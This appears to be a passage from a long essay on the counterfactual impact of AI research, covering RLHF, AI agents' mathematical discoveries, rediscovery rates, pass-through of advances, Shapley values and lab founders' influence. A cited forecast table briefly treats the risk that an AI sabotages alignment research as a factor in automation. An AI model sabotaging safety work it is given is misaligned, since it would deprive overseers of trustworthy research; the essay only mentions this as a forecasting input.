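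Schulman also said that a careful substitute could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT if people had edited the model's own answers over several rounds. This would have taken real work, and a single round of training on answers written by people would not have been enough. He knew the details better than either side in 2023, and his view is nearer to Christiano's.

### What later methods add

Researchers were already trying other ways to use human feedback before ChatGPT. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), published a month after the InstructGPT paper, a person comments on a model's answer, the model writes several revisions, and the researchers train it on the one that best takes the comment into account. On a simple test of revising text, removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, while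 smaller models succeeded less than 10% of the time. The ability therefore didn't depend on InstructGPT's extra training. As models grew, alternatives to RLHF that would have failed in 2019 became practical.

Developers have since replaced many of the human judges. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), a language model reads two answers and picks the better one. Reasoning models learn largely from problems whose answers a computer can check, though this doesn't help them learn tact. These methods show that human labels are replaceable now. They are weaker evidence that human labels were replaceable in 2022, because their developers already knew that RLHF worked, and many built on it.

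GPT-4's release in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT's, allows a better check on the 2023 estimates. If GPT-4 would have caused the same sensation without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought the rush of investment forward by about 15 weeks, and AGI by considerably less, since progress depends on more than money. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks then looks too high, unless ChatGPT started a race that GPT-4 would not have. But GPT-4 also used RLHF, so this tests only the effect of releasing ChatGPT.

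Without the work on RLHF itself, someone else would probably have produced an equally usable chatbot between a few months and two years later. The low estimate relies on Schulman's view of the substitutes and on the fact that Google already had chatbots and the compute to improve them. The high estimate allows for the fact that no team without ties to OpenAI's original group is known to have built such a chatbot in the two and a half years after GPT-3.

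## Do AI research agents make individual discoveries easier to replace?

If one researcher misses a discovery, other people might still make it, and now *AI research agents* might too. These are language models that can work on a problem for hours or days, running code, reading papers and often exchanging messages with other agents. Agents that anyone can rent increase the number of searchers, which shortens the expected wait for a discovery that someone missed. But the strongest models are unreleased and the largest searches cost millions of dollars, so the hardest discoveries may come to depend on a few companies.

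### How much have agents raised the rate of discovery?

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. If each problem had the same chance $r$ of falling in any month, then

$$(1-r)^6 = 0.68,$$

which makes $r$ about 6% and the mean wait about 16 months. In the 34 years before, the rate was below 1% a year, for a mean wait of more than a century.

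This is the rate at which people and AI solve famous problems for the first time. The easiest ones were probably solved first, so the rest may take longer. The rediscovery rate for the 32 solved problems should be higher than 6% a month, because current AI can evidently solve most of them.

Less famous results have become cheap. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them on 6 October. They estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total comes to about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. Anyone with access to the same model could have discovered most of these results in OpenAI's place, if they had thought to ask the question.

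Open questions far outnumber the agents working on them. Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* is a public website where anyone's agent can take a problem and submit a proof for a computer to check. At one point it showed 75 agents working on 71 problems, or about one in every 800 listed.

Agents also look for software flaws. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that AI accounts for most of this year's increase in disclosed flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used programs, but only a small share of the increase at Firefox and Microsoft. RAND's old estimate that others find 5.7% of secret flaws each year is therefore probably now too low for some programs.

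The largest mathematical results required much more than a rented agent. OpenAI used an unreleased model and about 10,000 agents for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, the company said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

Concentrating research in a few companies doesn't necessarily lengthen the wait for a result. By the rival-count formula, a thousand university groups with a 0.01% chance each per month would take about ten months to find it, while two companies with a 20% chance each would take under three. But if both companies work on something else, the wait goes back to about ten months.

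### Was OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof an independent discovery?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ any outside force. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million to whoever settles whether a smooth flow can *blow up*, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives the simpler Euler equations.

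Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Madrid for producing blowups with an outside force. On 15 August 2026, with a lot of help from language models, Buckmaster and Alpöge used it to show that the Euler equations blow up under a smooth force, but they didn't publish immediately.

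On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company then set its new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without any force. OpenAI moved more agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, and on 5 September, 88 hours after the start, they had proved that Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up under a smooth force. OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September, 12 hours after Buckmaster announced the Euler result, according to Quanta Magazine.

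Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and knew of almost nobody else who included a force in the equations. According to Scientific American, most experts leave it out because they assume it makes no difference. Buckmaster says he isn't accusing anyone, but he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his sessions and got no answer.

OpenAI could have arrived at the force without a leak, because two of the official problem's four versions allow one and OpenAI gave all four to different groups of agents. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, and that the proofs differ significantly.

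OpenAI first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A spokesperson later told the Australian broadcaster ABC that Buckmaster's prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) asked about all the earlier work. The two months include the breakthrough of 15 August but leave out most of the slower year before it.

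Even if no data leaked, OpenAI's discovery wasn't fully independent, because a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge prompted OpenAI to start work on the problem. The rumour gave a capable rival reason to think the problem was ready to be solved, as DeepMind's AlphaFold demonstration had. OpenAI would probably have tried its new model on the same problem fairly soon anyway.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. The official problem allows any smooth force, including zero, so this proof would have settled it too. This suggests that without OpenAI's answer, the prize question would have been settled about 73 days later, assuming the pair would have worked at the same pace.

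They could read OpenAI's proofs in the meantime, so the true delay may be longer. But Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes their strategy as one that experts had expected to work. They built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one exists nearby. Before OpenAI's announcement, Tao's *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) had described further blowup results as widely expected. So a delay of months seems much more likely than one of years.

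On the same day in November, Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu released a proof that the Euler equations blow up without a force. OpenAI had published the same theorem in September, so the two proofs count as a multiple only if the later team didn't rely on the earlier one.

### Which other cases are true multiples?

The clearest true multiple discovery came from a smaller problem. In February 2026, Epoch AI added some unsolved problems to its FrontierMath benchmark. By late March, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each solved the same one, according to *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026). The problem was about *hypergraphs*, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Unless the later models had access to the first solution, any of the three companies could have replaced the others in solving it.

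The record for factoring RSA numbers was broken twice in September 2026, 16 days apart. Researchers test the security of RSA encryption by trying to factor numbers on a public list, each the product of two primes. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020 (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). On 3 September, Eric Lu announced that he had factored an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. Weis's *RSA-896* (2026) gives the two primes.

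Both men used AI agents to adapt existing software to graphics chips. The longer number takes about 2.6 times as much work by the standard formula for this algorithm's running time, so Weis could have factored Lu's number too. Without Lu, somebody would probably have passed 862 bits about two weeks later. But *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) says that Weis's effort took ten days, so Weis may have started in response to Lu's announcement.

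Other groups were also close. *Is RSA broken?*, a monitoring site, lists a third number of 895 bits that was factored this year and attributes all three factorizations to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack 1024-bit RSA keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

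Two results on the Riemann hypothesis came 45 days apart. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spaced, is that the important zeros of a certain function all have real part ½. OpenAI's October release included a proof that none has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November Alpöge, using an internal Anthropic model, proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger result that implies the October one. OpenAI's proof uses a new *sieve*, a technique for counting primes, while Tao's first impression is that Alpöge's uses quite different mathematics. If Alpöge's proof didn't depend on OpenAI's work, then without OpenAI the October result would have come only about six weeks later.

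OpenAI faces a second allegation of a leak. In August it announced that a model had settled Gromov's soficity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, relays a claim that the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun believe the model learned from their ChatGPT conversations. Nobody has shown that it did. If it did learn from them, two discoveries could look independent even to OpenAI's own staff, because the model could pick up an idea in training that nobody at the company had read.

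### Do copies of one model find the same things?

A thousand copies of a model are not a thousand independent rivals. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a problem yields to the kinds of approach a model tends to try. If it does, each copy has a 1% chance of solving it, and if it doesn't, no copy ever will. The chance that at least one of $n$ copies succeeds is then

$$0.3\left(1 - 0.99^n\right).$$

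| Number of searchers | Copies of one model | Independent searchers, equally good on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 19% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 95% |

Running more copies after the first thousand achieves almost nothing, however cheap they are. But once one copy has found the answer, the model can evidently solve the problem, and another user would need about 100 attempts on average to find the answer again. Discoveries by a widely available model should therefore be very easy to replace, but discoveries outside its usual approaches may stay as hard to replace as before.

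Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer notes that a favourite trick of his appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". This suggests that the model reuses its methods, although Sauer points out that mathematicians do too. OpenAI encouraged its groups of agents to try different approaches to Navier–Stokes, which widens the search, but later shared the most useful insights between groups, which makes the agents more alike. Using models from different companies should also widen the search, but they may share many blind spots if they learned from much the same text.

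### Which kinds of research will AI speed up first?

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. The author scored five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning easier to speed up, and averaged these ratings with ratings from AI models. The weighted averages were 6.45 for capabilities research and 5.21 for safety research. The table splits the 1.24 gap by factor.

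| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk that the AI sabotages the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Plenty of data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
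| Labour scarcer than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |

The forecast depends mostly on how easily researchers can measure progress. An engineer who makes training cheaper can measure the saving, but a theorist often can't tell whether a new definition of deception helps make models safer. Alignment theory scored lowest of the ten areas, at 4.04. New algorithms for pretraining were an exception. Their progress is easier to measure, but they scored only 5.37 because experiments need so much compute. OpenAI's pretraining loss nevertheless began falling much faster the next month, though there is no evidence that AI agents were the cause.

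The author spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it is sensitive to the weights. Doubling the weight on compute would shrink the gap from 1.24 to about 0.14. Mertens and colleagues found that compute matters most at the frontier, which is some reason to give compute more weight. The author also notes that one jump in AI ability might speed up every area almost at once.

One commenter objected that task length will matter more as AI improves. Once models can do most tasks that take a week, testing whether a new model is better will also take a long time, which will slow capabilities research, while much alignment work could continue with tasks that take minutes or hours. The author was willing to defer on this point but still thought feedback mattered most.

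In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Demitri Africa divides research by task instead of by field. In March he expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He expected AI to help much less with turning a vague worry into a precise question, perhaps doubling the speed of that work, with no big change within 18 months. On this view, as execution gets easier, people who choose good questions become more valuable.

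The mathematical results of autumn 2026 partly support Africa's view. People had already stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely, OpenAI's staff chose the easier Euler problem as a step towards it, and the agents did the rest. But Africa had also guessed that AI would take over mathematical execution 6 to 12 months later than machine-learning experiments, and this happened sooner than he guessed. His 18-month estimate for choosing questions could also be too long.

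### Will AI soon reproduce today's safety results?

Suppose a safety result has a 0.5% chance per month of rediscovery by people, and that after $T$ months AI agents raise this to 10%. The mean wait without the original discoverer is

$$\frac{1-0.995^T}{0.005} + \frac{0.995^T}{0.1} \text{ months}.$$

Without agents, the wait would be 200 months, or almost 17 years. If agents become able to do this kind of work after one year, the wait falls to 21 months, and if that takes three years, it falls to 41 months. So even if capable agents arrive fairly late, they remove most of the delay for a result that people would have taken a long time to find again.

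If the January forecast is right, however, the delay would do more harm than its length suggests. In its scenario, capabilities research becomes ten times as fast in 2030, and alignment research follows in 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would make as much progress as it would in 20 years at today's pace. A safety result that AI could reproduce only in 2032 would be two years late, which might be too late for several generations of models that needed it.

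Africa's view implies that the delay depends more on the type of safety result. He expects AI to do work like training a sparse autoencoder on one more model, so a paper that does only this may be replaceable within months. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by contrast, gave researchers a reason to try sparse autoencoders. Agents could have run those experiments very quickly, but only after somebody saw why they were worth running.

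A good question is easy to copy once other people hear of it. After OpenAI's announcement, Tao warned that a rumour that someone is working on a big problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, and that researchers may stop sharing promising directions as a result. Academics who need credit have good reason to keep quiet, but safety researchers who mainly want the answer have reason to share the question, because they benefit if a company spends $15 million of computing on it, even if the company finds the answer first.

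## How do the effects of one capability advance and one alignment advance compare?

A capability advance brings advanced AI nearer by its counterfactual delay multiplied by its pass-through, the share of a delay in one result that becomes a delay for the whole field. Suppose a result would have appeared four months later without the lab that found it, and its pass-through is 10%. The lab has then brought advanced AI nearer by

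$$D \times p = 4 \text{ months} \times 0.1 = 0.4 \text{ months},$$

or about 12 days.

An alignment advance makes a difference if it would otherwise be missing when somebody needs it. If others would find it at a rate of $r$ per year, and there are $T$ years to go, the chance that it would still be missing is

$$e^{-rT}.$$

For small $r$ this is almost the same as $(1-r)^T$, but it also works for results that others would find within months. With $r = 0.1$ and $T = 3$, the result has a 74% chance of still being missing. With $r = 1$, which means an average wait of one year, the chance is only 5%. A rate of 0.1 is plausible for safety work that few people want, and a rate of 1 for techniques that improve products.

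### Why is pass-through usually below one?

Suppose that having a result makes the whole field $s$ times as fast. During a delay of $D$ months, the field without it does only $D/s$ months' worth of work, so it falls behind by $D(1 - 1/s)$. The pass-through is therefore

$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

A pass-through of 10% means the result speeds up the whole field by about 11%, which is a lot for one idea. Google DeepMind's research agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Even if training time were the only thing holding the field back, finding these improvements four months early would bring advanced AI only about a day closer.

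Most results speed up the field very little because researchers who lack one idea use the next best one or work on something else. New ideas also often have to wait for compute. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog.

For an idea that only saves compute, the total loss also has a ceiling. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a field that never finds a two-fold improvement ends up about six months behind. That calculation ignores other ideas, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates improve efficiency about 3.5-fold a year. If both kinds of growth continue, they make up for the missing idea in

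$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(4.1 \times 3.5)} \approx 0.26 \text{ years},$$

or about three months.

Pass-through approaches one when all other work has to wait for the result. Some research steps can only happen in order. For example, Epoch AI notes that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would first have to identify improvements and implement them. Pass-through could also rise if AI systems do most AI research. Forethought notes in a second report that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so one improvement can speed up the search for the next.

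### Which inputs does the answer depend on?

Twelve days and a 74% chance are not in the same units. To compare them, let $Q$ be the number of extra days of preparation that would do as much good as having the safety result when it is needed. The comparison is then between

$$Q\,e^{-rT} \quad\text{and}\quad D\,p.$$

If the result is worth 30 days, finding it is worth 22 days on average, more than the 12 days lost to the capability advance. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

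| Input (starting value) | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of the capability advance, $D$ (4 months) | 1 month: 3 days lost | 2 years: 73 days lost |
| Pass-through, $p$ (10%) | 1%: 1 day lost | 100%: 122 days lost |
| Rediscovery rate of the safety result, $r$ (0.1) | 0.02: 28 days gained | 1: 1.5 days gained |
| Years until someone needs it, $T$ (3) | 1 year: 27 days gained | 10 years: 11 days gained |
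| Worth of the safety result, $Q$ (30 days) | 1 day: 0.7 days gained | 1 year: 270 days gained |

The answer depends most on $Q$ and $p$, which nobody has measured. The measured lags between AI companies help estimate only $D$, and they do so unreliably.

The time remaining matters much more for a result with many rivals than for one with few. At $r = 1$, the chance that the result is still missing falls from 37% after one year to 0.005% after ten. The rate may also change. If it is 0.1 for two years and AI agents raise it to 1 for the third, the chance that the result is still missing after three years is 30%, compared with 74% if the rate stays at 0.1.

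A low rediscovery rate doesn't by itself make $Q$ large. At $r = 0.02$, there is a 94% chance that a piece of alignment theory would still be missing after three years. But if it would be worth a year of preparation when used, and there is only a 1% chance that anyone would use it, $Q$ is under four days.

The formula also leaves out that other researchers can build on early safety results, as two teams did with *Toy Models of Superposition*. Even a result that somebody else would have found in time can therefore make later results come sooner.

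### What if safety work also improves capabilities?

Some safety results also bring advanced AI nearer, which reduces their net benefit. If a safety result speeds up AI half as much as the capability advance above, the speedup reduces its net gain by 6 days, from 22 to 16.

The problem is worse for techniques that companies want, because commercial demand also makes them easier to replace. Take a training method with $r = 1$, meaning someone else would find it after a year on average, and a pass-through of 5%. Finding it early brings advanced AI 18 days closer. If the method is worth 30 days of preparation when needed, the expected safety gain is only 1.5 days. The method would have to be worth a full year of preparation to break even. Much of the disagreement about RLHF has this structure, and RLHF's defenders mostly relied on the benefit that the formula leaves out.

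In most other cases, spillover is probably a smaller worry. If capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by about twenty to one, the same amount of useful work makes up about twenty times as large a share of safety research as of capabilities research.

Capabilities research can also help safety. Researchers couldn't have discovered emergent misalignment without models good enough to generalise from insecure code to praise for tyrants. If a capability advance makes all safety research 1% more productive for three years, it adds about 11 days of preparation, nearly cancelling the 12 days it takes away. It is hard to know whether a particular advance does this, and people who work on capabilities have an obvious incentive to believe it does.

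### "Someone else would do it anyway"

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men co-founded OpenAI later that year.

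The same argument is common at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 (Fortune, 2026), he said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. In February of that year, Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

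Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder Open Philanthropy to work on the character of Anthropic's models, thinks this is the only kind of argument that could justify trying to build superintelligence now. He thinks the benefits alone don't justify the risk, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try.

The argument can be true of each lab but misleading about all of them together. Suppose advanced AI would arrive in 12 years without labs A, B and C. Lab A alone would build it in 6 years, lab B in 7 and lab C in 8. If the labs don't speed each other up, all three working at once would also take 6 years, so together they bring advanced AI forward by 6 years.

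| Lab | Years brought forward if it were the only one | Delay if only this lab stopped | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 year | 2.8 years |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1.8 years |
| C | 4 | 0 | 1.3 years |
| Total | | 1 year | 6 years |

Marginal accounting measures what changes if one lab stops and the others continue. If A stops, B finishes a year later than A would have, while nothing changes if B or C stops. This method credits A with one year and no lab with the other five.

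The Shapley value averages what each lab adds over every order in which the labs could have joined. Any of the three labs could have delivered the first four years, so each gets a third of them. Only A and B could have delivered the fifth year, so they split it, and only A could have delivered the sixth. A gets $4/3 + 1/2 + 1 \approx 2.8$ years, and the three labs' shares add up to six.

Shapley values divide up responsibility well, but they can be a poor guide to what to do next. Suppose a safety team must choose between a result worth 30 days, which another team will certainly find in time, and a result worth 10 days that nobody else will find. Its Shapley value is 15 days for the first project and 10 for the second, but the world gets both results only if the team chooses the second. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends optimising for Shapley value, and several critics have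 objected with examples like this one. They seem right when the other team's choice is fixed. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* questions whether anyone can sensibly divide an outcome among individuals at all, since so many people contribute to it.

### Does making no difference excuse anyone?

Philosophers have argued for decades about cases like Jonathan Glover's, in which someone else will take a job in a chemical weapons laboratory if you turn it down. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover defended the consequentialist view of such cases, that only the consequences of an act matter. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) uses the term *inefficacy argument* for the general claim that if one act makes no difference to the outcome, you have no reason based on the outcome to refrain from it.

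Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to consider only the effects of a single act when it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Petersson notes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit relied mainly on intuitions about cases where more people act than the harm requires. The three labs are such a case, since any one of them alone would bring advanced AI forward by at least four years.

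A consequentialist can reject the excuse without settling that dispute, because the labs' decisions affect one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that if B stopped, the other two would agree to stop too. The expected effect of B stopping is then 10% of six years, or about seven months, even though stopping alone would achieve nothing. Kagan (2011) makes a similar point about individual acts that seem too small to matter but have a small chance of triggering a large change.

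This kind of influence also works in the other direction. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, worries that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If each company continues because the others do, their shared belief that "someone else would do it anyway" helps make it true.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge for researchers who have concerns about the race but feel powerless to change it alone. The pledge takes effect only if enough people sign, so a researcher who signs loses nothing if too few others do. However, companies could still replace those who signed with people who hadn't.

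### What difference does taking a job make?

When someone takes a post, the next candidate does something else. Let $v_1$ be what the person would contribute in the post and $v_2$ what the next hire would contribute there. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be what each would contribute elsewhere. The effect of taking the post is

$$(v_1 - v_2) + w_2 - w_1.$$

The effect of taking a capabilities job depends partly on what the next candidate would do without it. Suppose a researcher in the job would bring advanced AI five days nearer, and the next candidate would bring it four days nearer. If the candidate would leave the field without the job, the researcher speeds up AI by one day by taking it. If the candidate would join a rival and bring AI three days nearer there, the researcher speeds it up by four days. Both figures are before subtracting whatever the researcher would have added in another job. "They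 would only have hired someone else" is therefore a good excuse when the next candidate would leave the field, but a weak one when several companies are competing for the same people.

The same formula suggests that taking a safety job is more valuable than the usual replaceability argument implies, because the runner-up may go on to do other safety work. In that case, the field gains almost a whole researcher. It gains only the difference between the two candidates if the runner-up leaves the field.

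On LessWrong, Terence Coelho asked how many of the best researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier AI for a year, if the companies could hire replacements immediately. One commenter, who admitted having no inside knowledge, guessed between 100 and 1,000. Halving the pace for a year means losing six months of progress, so by that guess each of these researchers would account for between four hours and two days. An average researcher would account for much less. A top researcher who left alone might too, since the remaining colleagues could take over the most important work.

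Companies pay a few people very high salaries, which suggests that they find them hard to replace. Those people may become easier to replace, though. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI systems automate more of their work.

When someone worried about AI risk turns down a capabilities job, the replacement's attitude to risk can matter more than their skill. One defender of working at frontier labs argues that such refusals slow progress only slightly and leave the companies full of people who don't take the risks seriously. The argument has some force, but it holds only if worried employees change what the company does. Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that neither was acting responsibly.

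Carlsmith separates the effect of Anthropic from the effect of his job there. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Even if he is wrong, he could still do good there, and his main uncertainty is whether he could do more somewhere else ($w_1$ in the formula).

### How far did safety-minded founders change the timeline?

The largest claims about individual influence concern the people who founded the leading labs. In early 2023, in messages reproduced in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka wrote that ideas and people from AI alignment, effective altruism and the related rationalist community had played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said this had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", though he was unsure about the details.

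In the discussion that followed, one person put the speed-up at about five years. Another gave only a 3% chance that it exceeded a decade. The most detailed reply argued that even if these founders had started the field on this path ten years early, advanced AI would arrive less than four years sooner. Chips would still have become cheaper without them, because video games and other industries paid for better ones, so whoever eventually tried to train large models would have found early progress much easier. This argument implies a pass-through below 40%, and it is the best case for the view that fundamentals matter more than founders.

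GPT-3 is the best evidence that Anthropic's founders were important. Dario Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built it before he co-founded Anthropic. Google had invented the transformer and had far more money, yet its executives didn't make language models a priority until ChatGPT came out. One critic guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have taken at least a few years longer. But Cottier estimates that someone else would have needed only six months to develop GPT-3 or find the scaling laws, which suggests the founders mattered less.

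These figures measure different things. If a product like ChatGPT would otherwise have come three years later, and 40% of that delay would have carried over to advanced AI, then the product sped up advanced AI by about 14 months. A speed-up of a year or two therefore seems plausible, while five years would require a much longer delay or a much larger share of it carrying over. Anthropic's founding probably had a smaller effect. One of its early investors says the company would easily have raised the money elsewhere.

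People also disagree about whether those years were worth having. Some argue that an early start leaves more time to study weak systems before dangerous ones appear, because no stockpile of cheap chips builds up that could speed later progress. The boom that followed ChatGPT weakens this argument because it also funded many more chips. The community that helped found the labs also built much of the safety field. One commenter guessed that without that community, people would have put about a hundredth as much direct effort into safety, and wasn't sure that five more years would have made up for the loss.

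Even if individuals rarely change the timeline by much, 12 days can matter. If an extra year of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point, 12 days lower it by about 0.03 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that is about 2.6 million lives in expectation. The same calculation gives 4.8 million for the safety result's 22 days, so large stakes make both effects important without changing which is larger.

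People who want AI sooner can argue in the same way. About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it 12 days earlier would save about 200,000 lives.
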